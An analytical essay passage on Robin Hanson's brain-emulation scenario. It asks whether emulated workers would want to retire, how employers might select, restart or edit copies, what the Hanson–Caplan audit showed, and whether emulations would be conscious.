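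Another objection is that people's minds may decline mainly because their cells do. Lemire lists lost neurons, inflammation and missing hormones among the causes, and notes that about a third of people who reach 90 can expect dementia. In *Can you think of exceptions?*, a comment thread on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, one participant argued similarly that muscle and liver cells also get worse with age although their tasks never change, so brains need no special theory. Another replied that this does not show that all mental decline comes from the cells. The thread also discussed the old observation that scientists rarely give up an outdated theory, which disappears only when they die. One commenter doubted that failing intelligence could explain this, because the average loss is only about five IQ points a decade.

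These explanations lead to different forecasts for an em. If cell damage causes the decline, engineers could copy a 50-year-old's brain without the processes that damage it, and the em might stay as quick as the person was when scanned. Hanson's reason for retiring it would then no longer apply. If learning causes the decline, the em would keep declining even on perfect hardware.

Evidence from people can't easily separate the effects of experience from those of aging cells, because people with more experience also have older cells. Hanson's book, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, reports that painters who develop their work gradually through experiment tend to do their best work between 46 and 52, while those who start from a new concept do theirs between 24 and 34. Both groups' cells presumably age at the same rate, which suggests that how people use their experience matters too. But a painter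 who is past the age of their best work may still be able to learn a new trade.

The table shows whether an em would keep each reason for retiring. For most reasons, this depends on the em's new circumstances as well as on how accurate the copy is.

| Reason for retiring | Human evidence | Does it survive copying? | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure for its own sake | Chan and colleagues: 85–89% of lottery winners keep working, though many buy more time off | Yes | Whether the em can still do what it enjoys |
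| Bodily pain and illness | Chan and colleagues: poor health is one of the things that force people to retire | Mostly not | The simulated body, and whether an owner adds pain |
| Mental fatigue | Slate Star Codex, quoting Hanson: performance falls about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it | Daily tiredness probably does; long-term weariness may not | How much brain chemistry engineers copy, and how much rest the em gets |
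| Boredom | Chan and colleagues: winners with rewarding jobs are more likely to stay in them | Yes, and it may grow | How long the em's career is, and how much the work changes |
| Family | Chan and colleagues: people who leave for family or other interests avoid the steep declines in mental health linked to being pushed out | Yes, but the family may be out of reach | The em's speed, and whether the family accepts it |
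| Savings | Cesarini and colleagues: a prize of a million kronor leads about two winners in a hundred to stop work | The condition does; the money may not | What the em owns, and how cheaply it can live |
| A finite life | *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization*: in theory, people may stop with less saved as death becomes likelier | Often weaker | How long the em expects to run |
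| Social custom | Cesarini and colleagues: 65 is the usual age in Sweden, and prizes do not clearly change it | At first | Which age counts, and what other ems do |
| A less flexible mind | Fortune: tech workers face repeated effort to learn new technology | Disputed | Whether learning or cell damage causes the decline |

### An employer's reason and an em's wish

If Hanson is right that an em's mind becomes rigid after a century or two, its employer would have a reason to replace it, but the em might still want to stay. Hanson usually says that ems "must" retire, and he told Future Thinkers that an em whose employer is going to replace it anyway "might as well retire". That is sensible advice for someone with no better option, but people who take it may still much prefer to keep their jobs.

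Statistics on human workers can hide the same difference. *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (Center for Retirement Research, 2026) describes an economist's comparison of the rates at which workers aged 55 and over left work before and after the launch of ChatGPT, accounting for education and earnings. Exits rose more, in relative terms, in occupations more exposed to AI. The figures count everyone who stopped working, which may include some people who were glad to leave and others who would have stayed another ten years. A count of retired ems would not distinguish between these groups either.

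An em that noticed itself falling behind might come to want retirement. Learning a new method might take it ten times as long as it once did, and it might be tired of losing to younger copies. Hanson also expects older ems to prefer peace to excitement, and he points out that they could watch older copies of themselves in the same job to learn what to expect. If those copies seemed happy in retirement, the em would have better evidence than any human worker has that retirement would suit it. But the em might not feel this way, even if its mind had become as rigid as Hanson expects.

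Rigidity could also make an em want to stay in its job, because a worker who finds change difficult may be most comfortable doing what it has done for a century. Hanson thinks that older ems would form stronger attachments. Work also gives people more than pay. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, whose theory Chan and colleagues discuss, listed structured time, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. The evidence that people who lose their jobs miss the social contact is weak, but they do seem to miss the status, structure and purpose. An em could miss these too, since none of them depends on having a body.

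An em might also resist retirement to protect its mental abilities. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different retirement rules and found that early retirement causes a marked drop in mental ability, and later researchers confirmed this in Britain and the United States. The usual explanation is that people lose abilities they stop using. If that also holds for ems, retiring an em for being slow would make it slower.

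An em therefore inherits a set of tendencies, and what it wants at any time also depends on its circumstances. Suppose engineers copy three nurses who all say they want to retire. One has sore feet, one wants to spend her days in the garden, and one is waiting for her pension. Their ems say the same thing on waking. After a month in a virtual hospital, the em of the nurse with sore feet may enjoy the work and sign on for another year. The gardener's em may still want to retire, if a virtual garden satisfies it. The third may discover that it has no pension and decide to keep working until it has saved enough.

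Conversely, a nurse who loves her job and has never thought of retiring might have an em that longs to stop after eighty years on the same ward. Engineers could not conclude from any of these cases that the copy was bad. To check the em that signed on for another year, they would need to know what its original would have done if her feet had stopped hurting, and she might have signed on too.

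## What choosing and altering the people copied would do to the wish

The nurses in these examples are ordinary people, and the engineers copied them as they were. An employer would be choosier. Employers could scan unusual people, save them at an unusually good moment, or edit the copies afterwards, so working ems might not want to retire even if nearly everyone eventually does.

The choice of person matters much more with ems than in ordinary hiring. Today, a hospital that needs a thousand nurses must hire a thousand different people, and most of them will want to retire one day. With ems, it could scan one nurse and run a thousand copies of her. If only one worker in 10,000 never wanted to retire, a country with ten million workers would still have a thousand such people, which is as many as Hanson's estimate of em wages assumes. Nearly all ems could therefore have a trait that is very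 rare among people.

### Docile workers or brilliant ones

In his first review on Econlib, Caplan asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson later said Caplan predicted that all ems would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan (2016) replied that this overstated his view. He thought a large majority would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and a post on Econlib (2016) presents emulation as a quicker way to the same result. Caplan also debated Hanson in New York that autumn. Skenazy (2016) reports in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* that Caplan pointed out that people had bred lovable dogs from fierce wolves, and said people would do the same with copied humans.

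Hanson thinks competition would favour whatever combination of person, training, adjustments and working habits produced the most per subjective minute. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the best evidence about such workers is the most productive people in the world today or in history, and says those he knows are "not remotely" robot-like. None of the dozens of productivity articles he used when writing his book claimed that robot-like workers did best in modern jobs. Caplan pointed him instead to research on the economics of slavery, which Hanson reviewed in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias. Whether slavery pays is a separate question from what kind of person an employer would copy.

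Neither of them has direct evidence, because no employer has ever been able to copy a worker. Today's most productive people can usually quit, so they have little need to be docile. An employer who owned a saved copy might prefer a slightly less brilliant nurse who never argued. But when wages barely cover running costs, a small difference in output can decide which firm survives, so employers would give up brilliance for docility only if docility itself raised output. In his comparison with dogs, Caplan also overstates what scanning can do. Breeding produced animals unlike any wolf, but scanning can only select the most docile of the people who already exist.

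Owners might also want docile ems for reasons other than profit. In *My Caplan Turing Test* (2016) on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tried to state Caplan's view and suggested that people might enjoy dominating creatures they didn't respect, even if those creatures produced less. Caplan answered that docile slaves are more profitable. If profit is the reason, evidence about what makes workers productive is relevant to the dispute.

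It bears less directly on retirement, because docility and wanting to keep working are different traits. A humble nurse may look forward to retiring for forty years, while a company founder who quarrels with everyone may never intend to stop. The lottery winners who kept working tended to like their jobs or identify with them, which doesn't require docility. So even if Hanson is right that ems would be brilliant and difficult, perhaps few of them would want to retire. He expects ems to work long hours, and Slate Star Codex takes him to mean that most would be copies of people who enjoy hard work and don't miss leisure.

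Competition would also act only on traits that affect an em's output while it is working. A nurse who means to retire in a century and works hard until then is as useful as one who never means to retire, but one who spends an hour of every shift planning for retirement is less useful. Employers would therefore have a strong reason to avoid copying people who want to stop soon, but little reason to avoid people who want to stop eventually.

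How selective employers would have to be also depends on what they ask of workers. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his suggestion that owners might select digital workers who enjoy living much like slaves. One participant called it fanciful to select people willing to hand all their earnings to an employer, since workers on subsistence wages would have almost nothing to hand over. On this view, employers would instead need people willing to create copies that will earn low wages. If many people are willing, employers hardly need to select.

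Another participant added that egoists who don't identify with their copies would agree to almost anything on the copies' behalf, and that many such people probably exist already. But selecting them wouldn't remove the wish to retire, because an egoist who doesn't care whether her copies ever rest may care very much about her own retirement, and each copy would care just as much about its own.

### The audit

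Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that no simple standard theory settles this. He said that if owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details were wrong. Hanson thought the docility of ems made little difference to most of his book, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

Caplan used a random number generator to choose five pages from three of the book's six sections, those on economics, organisation and sociology. On Econlib he quoted passages from these pages and judged each one. One passage says that ems never get physically ill, so they can't fake sickness to get out of something. It suggests they might come to expect bouts of temporary mental illness instead. Caplan answered that robot-like ems wouldn't be inclined to make excuses for anything. Another passage says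 ems could take comfort from knowing that their clan, the group of copies made from one person, had planned most of the disturbing events in their lives. Caplan replied that ems would mainly be disturbed by doing a bad job for their human creators. He ended by admitting that he didn't quite know how to score the exercise, but he lowered his estimate from 90% wrong to 80%.

Hanson counted 23 quoted passages. He set aside four because Caplan had misread two, said he couldn't judge a third, and disputed only the word "participate" in the fourth. Caplan accepted seven of the other 19 and rejected 12, which makes the book 63% wrong by his verdicts. Six of the rejections came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. Without those six, Hanson says, the figure would be 31%.

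That last figure depends on the assumption that Caplan would otherwise have accepted all six disputed passages. Leaving them out gives six rejections out of 13, or 46%. The 63% is also questionable, because three of the seven passages Hanson counts as accepted drew only the comment "Very vague, but ok." If those three count as failures, Caplan rejected 15 of the 19, or 79%, which is close to his own estimate.

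The exercise shows that the book depends on the character of ems more than Hanson had expected, at least on the pages sampled. By Hanson's count, half of Caplan's objections follow from a single assumption. But the scores measure how far Caplan agrees with Hanson, and can't show which of them is right about ems. Caplan was also the only judge, and the passages he quoted contain only some of the roughly 35 claims Hanson finds on the five pages.

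The audit also doesn't show how many ems would want to retire. Retired ems come up in only one passage, where Hanson argues that their interest in secure property might help protect human wealth. Caplan said this was basically right if ems were robot-like.

### The rested copy

Employers could also change what working ems want by choosing when to save them, even if the people copied aren't unusual. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember anything from one day to the next. The employer lets the em sleep for one night, saves it, and starts a copy in the morning. When the copy gets tired, the employer lets it finish its operation, deletes it, and starts another from the same saved state, so the surgeon never needs a second night's sleep.

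An employer would get about a tenth more output by replacing a worker with a fresh copy every hour, based on the fatigue figures in Hanson's book. A nurse who starts fresh and loses 0.1% of her productivity a minute averages 97% of her best over an hour. She then needs a six-minute break, which lowers her average to about 88%. If a fresh copy replaces her every hour instead, nobody needs the break and output stays at 97%.

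Suppose the nurse starts wanting to stop once her performance has fallen by 10%, which takes 100 minutes without a break. If the employer runs each copy for only an hour, no copy ever gets tired enough to want a rest, even though the employer hasn't changed her preferences.

These figures describe only the tiredness that builds up over an hour or two. Taken literally, they imply that a nurse who took all her breaks could work for ever, so they leave out whatever makes people need sleep. They also leave out the weariness and boredom that build up over years, which restarting would prevent more completely. Ten thousand copies that each work for one day do about 27 years of nursing in total, but each remembers only the nurse's life up to when she was saved and at most one day of the work.

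However, a wish to retire that she already had would survive, because it is a standing desire and part of what the employer saved. If she had decided to stop in a month, every copy would end before the month was up. An employer who didn't want the copies to have this wish could use a version saved before she made that decision.

The employer could even search for the best moment to copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes saving an em regularly and finding the state in which it works best. The employer would then run a copy of that state for each short task and delete it afterward. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. That is much more than the tenth gained by skipping breaks, because he also counts sleep, boredom, distractions and the gap between a person's best moments and their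 average ones. He also suggests putting copies through long psychological tests and staged situations to learn where their loyalties lie. An employer could similarly offer retirement to copies saved on hundreds of different mornings, then keep the version from the morning when the most copies refused.

Slate Star Codex describes several similar possibilities for holidays. An employer could give an em one holiday and start every copy from the end of it. Or one em could stay on holiday permanently while the employer made a thousand copies of it each morning, had them work for 24 hours, and then deleted them. Every copy would remember a life of leisure, yet about 99.9% of the employer's ems would be at work at any moment. An em could also take its holiday at 1,000 times its working speed, so that a week off lasted about ten minutes by the clock. This would save time but not money, because ten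 minutes at that speed uses about as much computing as a week at working speed.

Constant restarts suit only some jobs. Hanson pointed out to a reader of Caplan's first review that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. An em that gives injections can start afresh every hour, but one that looks after the same patients for a month needs to remember them. Shulman proposes saving the em again once it has learned what the job requires and using the new copy for short parts of the task. At least a few ems would still have to work for long stretches to do that learning. They could grow tired of the work, and their employer might learn from them when to save the next copy.

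### Copies that live for the group

Shulman thinks competition would go further and favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Members would accept deletion, which self-concerned ems would try to escape. If wages only just cover running costs, even a modest advantage in output would let the group outbid other ems for hardware, until the others could no longer afford to run. Regular deletion would also stop members' values from drifting, because an em would be deleted before it could come to care more about its own retirement than about the group.

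Some people already think they would survive in a copy, and they might not mind ending if other copies carried on. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. Shulman notes, though, that the survey covered only a person's future replacement, not copies that exist side by side. A nurse might be happy to wake up in a new body but unhappy to learn that another copy had retired in her place.

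In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that contracts and property rights would bring most of the same gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an em could agree to end when it could no longer pay its way. He expects this to favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but thinks that would take much less selection than loyal devotion to a group. An em that accepted the terms could still want to retire, just as a worker who signs a contract without a pension can still want a pension.

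He also argues that biological and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making them much more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. A group that ran only brief copies of one central em would innovate less, because there might be no known way to merge what different copies had learned into a single mind.

His argument is stronger against remaking a whole personality than against removing one wish. Evolution shaped people to raise children and get on with their neighbours as well as to work, so an employer who cared only about work might be able to improve them somewhat. And if some excellent nurses already have no wish to retire, an employer could copy them without losing any agility.

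### Editing the copy

If no suitable person exists, an employer might edit one with the small adjustments Hanson calls tweaks. For example, he thinks ems might suppress their sexual desires with a tweak that works like castration, perhaps one that can be switched on and off. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues that such tweaks would be enough to remove almost every thought that isn't about work.

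Psychiatric drugs already change what people want, Alexander points out, and simulated ones would be easier to control. An em has no heart or liver to damage, and engineers could apply the simulated drug to only one small region of the brain. They could test it on thousands of copies of the same person and reload any copy that died. Alexander concludes that employers would have no reason not to keep every worker on a simulated stimulant all the time, and they could raise the dose if an em's attention wandered.

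However, a nurse whose attention never wanders might be a worse nurse, because she could miss the patient who has gone quiet in the next bed. The stimulant might also stop her from thinking about the garden without removing her wish to retire, since she can want to retire without thinking about it. We could test this by lowering the dose and asking her again.

Alexander's other example is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. In an em it would take only a line of code. Ems that controlled their own reward centres could feel as good at work as anywhere else, which Alexander thinks would make questions about leisure irrelevant. He considers it worse than slavery for an employer to have that control. An employer could reward the nurse for thinking about the ward and make her thoughts of the garden feel flat. On Schroeder's theory this would gradually change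 what she wants, because what she wants is whatever drives her reward system's learning. On Smithies's theory she would stop wanting to retire once she no longer tended to enjoy imagining it. If she also stopped saving for retirement and asking about it, she would no longer want it on the action-based theory either.

Employers might not want contented workers. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, argues that owners could adjust how ems feel with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whatever feelings made the ems most productive. He therefore warns against guessing how ems would feel from how we would feel in their place. He also gives little weight to surveys in which people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. A moderately cheerful mood may have helped our ancestors by showing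 others that they were doing well, and an employer might have no use for that.

Bostrom thinks the most productive mood might be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. An anxious em could be productive and still want desperately to stop. So employers who tuned ems for output alone might remove the wish to retire, leave it unchanged, or strengthen it, depending on what made ems work best.

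### When a copy stops being evidence about people

If a million working ems turned down retirement, but all were copied from one person as they were on one morning, their refusals would be evidence of only what that person wanted that morning, not of what people in general want. If the employer had chosen that person and that morning because the copies would refuse, the refusals would show only that someone, at some moment, would turn down retirement. It would still be a human answer, because the original would presumably have refused too if asked at that moment.

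An edited copy may give an answer that its original would not have given. Engineers could check this by starting two copies from the same saved state, editing one, and offering both retirement. If their answers match, the edit probably didn't affect the answer, and the edited copy is as good a guide to the original's wishes as the unedited one. If only the unedited copy accepts, the other's refusal is evidence of the edit's effect. Engineers would need to repeat the comparison after a longer run, since some differences may take years to appear.

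Some edits that change the answer still pass this test. Suppose the nurse was depressed when the engineers scanned her, and her em stops asking to retire once they treat the depression. Doctors treat depression in people too, and few people would say that a patient's wishes after treatment aren't human. The treated em's answer is good evidence of what the nurse would want if she were well. A dose that no living brain could tolerate is different. No person could be in that condition, so the em's answer shows only what can be done to a copy of a human mind.

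Small edits can also add up. If engineers made a thousand adjustments and compared each version only with the one before, they might never notice a difference, even if the last version had nothing in common with the nurse except her skills. To catch the change, they would have to compare every version with the unedited original. Bostrom expects competition to make emulations drift from their human form in this way. He thinks later artificial minds might not be motivated by pleasure or pain at all.

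To learn what people in general would want as ems, researchers would have to scan people chosen at random, leave the copies unedited, and run them without restarts long enough for the copies to get bored. An employer in a competitive market would have little reason to pay for that.

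## Whether an emulated human would be conscious

An em could be an accurate, unedited copy of the nurse and ask every week to retire without feeling tiredness, boredom or anything else. Philosophers call felt experience phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system.

Caplan thinks ems would feel no more than paper in a shredder, so he calls his own forecast "a great outcome". In his forecast, most ems would be slaves, but biological humans would be rich and safe, and nobody would suffer. In a summary of his views on Econlib, he grants that ems' lives would be hard, "if not hellish", if they were conscious. He then asks why "mere simulations" would be conscious, but doesn't discuss the question further. A reader, Silas Barta, asked what Caplan thought stopped computers from being conscious, and got no answer in the thread.

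Caplan argues that Hanson silently answers the question he claims to set aside, and bases this largely on how little of the book covers biological humans. If Hanson really took no side, Caplan says, about half the book would be about them, but only about 2% is. In his rejoinder on Econlib, he called it "bizarre" to defend this by saying that little happens to biological humans, because on Hanson's own account they become fabulously wealthy and idle almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of their religion and politics.

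The page count is weak evidence that a writer thinks ems are conscious. An economist who thought they were unfeeling machines could still write mostly about them, because they do nearly all the work. Even their love lives, which Caplan thinks it silly to discuss, might affect how they work and whom they obey. Caplan's verdict that his scenario would be a great outcome depends on ems feeling nothing, and he gives no argument for that.

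### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that an accurate em would be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). He describes functional organisation by listing a system's components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. He holds that any two systems with the same organisation, described finely enough to fix everything they would do, have the same experiences. To defend this, he assumes the opposite and looks for absurd results. Applied to the nurse, the argument runs as follows:

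1. Suppose that a silicon copy of the nurse has exactly her functional organisation but feels nothing.
2. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn the chemical and electrical signals around it into digital ones and back. The neighbouring neurons receive the signals they would have received anyway, so her behaviour doesn't change.
3. The surgeons replace the neuron next to it, connect the two chips directly, and continue until no neurons remain. She talks and acts normally throughout.
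4. She had full experience at the start and, by assumption, has none at the end. So her experience either vanishes at one step or fades over many.
5. If it vanishes at one step, swapping a single neuron for a chip and back would switch her experience off and on. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
6. If it fades, then at some stage she is conscious and thinking clearly but wrong about nearly everything she feels. Chalmers imagines a man at a basketball game who raves about the bright red uniforms while seeing a tepid pink, and who complains of a throbbing headache while feeling the mildest twinge.
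7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so she probably keeps her experience throughout, and the silicon copy is conscious.

This shows at most that the copy feels something. To argue that it feels the same things, Chalmers imagines a silicon copy that sees blue where the original sees red. If the brain were replaced a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to make a difference large enough to notice, since ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth alongside the original, with a switch between the two. Each flip would change the colour the person saw, but the person would never notice, because the brain's organisation would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. If he is right, the em's weariness on its last night shift would feel just as the nurse's would have.

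### Where critics resist

Some critics dispute the argument's first step, in which a chip replaces a single neuron. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that a perfect silicon neuron is possible, because real neurons also carry out the chemical processes that keep them alive, which no list of inputs and outputs captures. Chalmers replies that his principle concerns only systems that do share the brain's organisation. If silicon can't share it, the principle could still be true, but it wouldn't apply to ems. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen likewise notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only neurons and similar cells could have the right organisation.

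Most objections concern the stage when chips have replaced only some of the neurons. Searle imagines a patient whose sight is failing as the chips go in. Doctors hold up a red object, and the patient wants to shout "I'm going totally blind" but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient has no way to form this new thought. The remaining neurons do exactly what they did before, and the chips do exactly what the neurons they replaced did, so nothing in the brain corresponds to the patient's panic.

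Other critics accept that a clear-headed person could be badly wrong about their own experience. Some people with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers says that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas the half-replaced person reasons as well as anyone. Mogensen tries to avoid the faded stage. He suggests that experience may depend on a large pattern of brain activity as a whole. Replacing parts of the pattern might then leave it unsettled whether the person was conscious at all, rather than give them a definite but paler experience. He calls his reliance on this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply.

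The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises what seems the most damaging objection. Chalmers is trying to persuade people who doubt that a silicon copy's reports about its feelings are reliable. Those people have the same reason to doubt the reports of someone who is half silicon. Clear-headed people are usually right about what they feel, but everyone who has confirmed this had a biological brain, and the argument is partly supposed to show that it holds for other brains too. The argument therefore makes it harder to deny that ems are conscious, and Chalmers claims no more than that, saying he offers grounds for plausibility and not a proof.

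### From chips to an ordinary computer

The argument so far covers a brain with one chip for each neuron, but most ems would presumably run on computers in which each processor does the work of many neurons. Chalmers extends the series to cover this case by replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over each other's jobs and keep written records until one person does everything. He says that if the records preserve the causal organisation, the experience survives too, though it doesn't belong to that person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, applies the same reasoning to a brain in which a computer connected by radio takes over the work of one neuron at a time.

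Integrated information theory (IIT), devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, rules out this extension. In *Consciousness* (2014), he and Christof Koch start from five features that they think every experience has: it exists, it has parts, it is specific, it is unified and it has definite limits. They work out what a physical system must be like to have these features. Unity is measured by a number called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much of the system's power over its own past and future states would be lost if it were cut where the cut does least damage. Φ is zero if the parts do just as well separately. This includes any network in which signals only travel forwards, because later parts cannot affect earlier ones. Where groups of parts overlap, only the group with the highest Φ is conscious, according to the theory.

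A conventional computer does badly by this standard. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), it would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran, so it would be unconscious even if it simulated a brain's activity in great detail. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes a simple case from Findlay and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a stored-program computer can perfectly simulate another system of on-off elements without having, by IIT's measure, that system's experience.

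Under IIT, however, a silicon brain whose parts affected each other much as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as a person. So two ems of the nurse could give the same answers while one, on brain-like hardware, felt exhausted and the other, on a rented server, felt nothing. If her employer moved her from the first machine to the second to save money, she would stop feeling anything but keep working.

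Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on gradual replacement to argue against IIT. In the nurse's case, IIT implies that if engineers gradually moved her brain from separate chips to a shared processor, her experience would shrink or disappear without her noticing. A supporter of IIT can reply that what a system does is distinct from what it feels, so its reports need not match its feelings. But this reply requires accepting the mismatch that Chalmers finds so hard to believe.

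Kanai and Ma agree with IIT that consciousness must depend on a system's own causal structure and not on how an observer describes it. But they object to treating individual hardware elements as the system's parts. A real part might be a combination of many elements that act together, and the structure formed by these combinations might be brain-like even if the circuit diagram isn't. They admit that this position is disputed.

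Kanai and Ma also state the functionalist view exactly. K(P) is the causal organisation of a system P, meaning the states it really distinguishes and how each would respond if somebody interfered with any other. The assumption is that some feature of experience, Q, depends only on this organisation, so that Q(P) = F(K(P)) for some rule F. If the nurse's brain B and her em M have the same organisation, then K(B) = K(M), so Q(B) = Q(M). They say themselves that the proof is almost trivial. Critics can dispute the assumption about Q and the test for having the same organisation. A film of a brain, a stored wiring map and a giant table of ready-made answers all fail that test, while a conventional computer may or may not pass.

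No real em would match the nurse's organisation exactly, so they add a version for approximate matches. If the two organisations differ by less than ε, and a difference in organisation can change experience by at most L times as much, then the two experiences differ by less than Lε. If slight changes in brain chemistry greatly alter how people feel, L is large, and an em with a small error might have very different experiences from the nurse's.

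### Living tissue

Biological views deny consciousness to a wider range of machines. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) questions whether computation is ever enough for consciousness. Seth's shorter essay, *The illusion of conscious AI*, gives three reasons why people overestimate the chances of a conscious machine, which apply to ems to different degrees.

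People assume that anything intelligent must be conscious, especially if it uses language. This assumption matters a great deal for chatbots but less for ems, because the case for an em's consciousness rests on its copied brain and not on how well it talks.

Seth also argues that a brain doesn't divide cleanly into "mindware" and "wetware" the way a computer divides into software and hardware, and that a single neuron is a vastly complex biological factory. This applies to ems because making one means separating the pattern from the tissue. Engineers could respond by modelling more of each neuron, including its metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps a cell alive.

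Seth also argues that consciousness may come from being alive, and a more detailed emulation wouldn't answer that objection. A simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive, just as Searle's simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework by Shamil Chandaria and colleagues for assessing machine consciousness, lists what Seth thinks may be needed: a body that continually rebuilds itself, a brain that monitors the body's internal condition, and a stake in its own survival. The computer running an em does nothing to keep itself in existence, even though the em stops existing if the power fails.

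According to the same framework, Seth thinks that if computation alone is not sufficient for consciousness, that very likely rules out consciousness in digital machines. He therefore does not have to prove that life is necessary for consciousness. Strictly, though, showing that computation is not sufficient would remove the main reason for thinking that ems are conscious without showing that they aren't.

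The philosopher Ned Block's "meat hypothesis" is narrower. Block distinguishes the role a process plays from the physical thing that plays it, and suggests that consciousness may depend on both. *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine* gives electrochemical processing as an example of what might be needed. In the nurse's brain, ions and chemical transmitters carry the signals that lead her to say she is tired. In her em, stored numbers would carry them instead. Every creature we are confident is conscious has both the roles and the meat, so studying them can't easily show which matters. *AI and Consciousness* groups Seth's and Block's views with that of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who also ties minds to metabolism.

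In a joint comment in *Nature* in October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi judged consciousness in today's kind of digital, silicon-based system "extraordinarily unlikely", as quoted in Science and Culture's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?* (2026). They were writing about AI, but the case for conscious ems relies on an assumption they call "fatally flawed", that the right computation is enough whatever runs it. Their agreement has limits, since the comment presents the view that biological properties are necessary, whereas *What we are is more than what we do* says that a silicon brain with the right causal structure would leave "no room" for that requirement.

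Chalmers replies to biological views in general that nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and that no known difference between them explains why only neurons could. Kanai and Ma similarly ask anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious to name the structure it lacks. Seth and Block name candidates, but neither has shown how metabolism or ions produce experience. One philosophical blogger writes in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* that they read Seth's paper hoping to revise their view substantially, but it hardly changed. The arguments on both sides leave considerable doubt, and Caplan is much more confident about the paper shredder than they justify.

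### What the em would say about it

Asking the em how it feels wouldn't help much in deciding whether it is conscious. An accurate copy of the nurse would say its shift had been exhausting whether or not it felt exhausted, because the copied mechanism produces the words she would have produced. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the em is conscious should still think so after hearing the complaint, if the em was equally likely to complain whether or not it was conscious.

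A human colleague's complaint is better evidence of feeling than an em's. A nurse knows from her own case that a living human brain can feel what it reports, and her colleague has the same kind of brain. An em copied from the nurse would share her brain's organisation but not its material, and we can't learn from its reports whether the organisation or the material produces feeling. Its reports would be informative only if they differed from what she would have said. But if it said that all its feelings had gone, engineers would suspect a bad copy.

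An em would have the same difficulty convincing anyone else that it was conscious, however sure it was. An em of Caplan would wake up remembering his view that ems feel nothing. It would presumably soon decide that this view was wrong, since it would believe it was seeing and hearing things. The original Caplan could reply that he had expected it to say that. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, asked what would make an em care about its future if it believed that ems had no experiences that mattered. Most ems would probably believe that they had feelings and plan their retirements on that basis.

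Most people might come to believe that emulated humans are conscious. Chalmers expects that once friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and still behave normally, few people will seriously think they lack consciousness. He is probably right about how people would react, but Seth would expect the same reaction even if emulated humans were not conscious, because fluent speech makes people attribute feelings to machines.

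### Sandberg's precaution

If neither theory nor testimony can settle the matter, people would have to decide how to treat ems without knowing what they feel. Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes that researchers who simulate animals should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Under this rule, someone who wouldn't hurt a mouse for a trivial reason shouldn't simulate hurting one either. Sandberg also told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that even those who doubt that emulated people feel anything, or deserve rights, should assume that they do.

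If ems feel nothing, the burden of this caution depends on what it requires. An employer who doesn't torture the nurse's em loses only whatever extra work the torture would have produced. Never ending an em is a much greater burden. Sandberg himself points out that early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations. If it would be wrong to switch off a person in that condition, it would be wrong to switch off these emulations too, and there might be large numbers of such "patients" using up resources with no realistic hope of a cure. He is unsure whether it would be acceptable to store them until someone can make a better version.

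Retiring short-lived copies would cost far more. Suppose an employer runs ems at 1,000 times human speed, starts a new copy for each task of one subjective hour, and then retires that copy to human speed, at a thousandth of the running cost. A new copy would retire every 3.6 seconds. After an hour of clock time, the 1,000 retirees would together cost as much to run as the one working copy, and after a day the retirees would cost 24 times as much. Caplan expects the cost of treating ems kindly to keep rising as their economy grows, and he gives this as one reason people would not start doing so.

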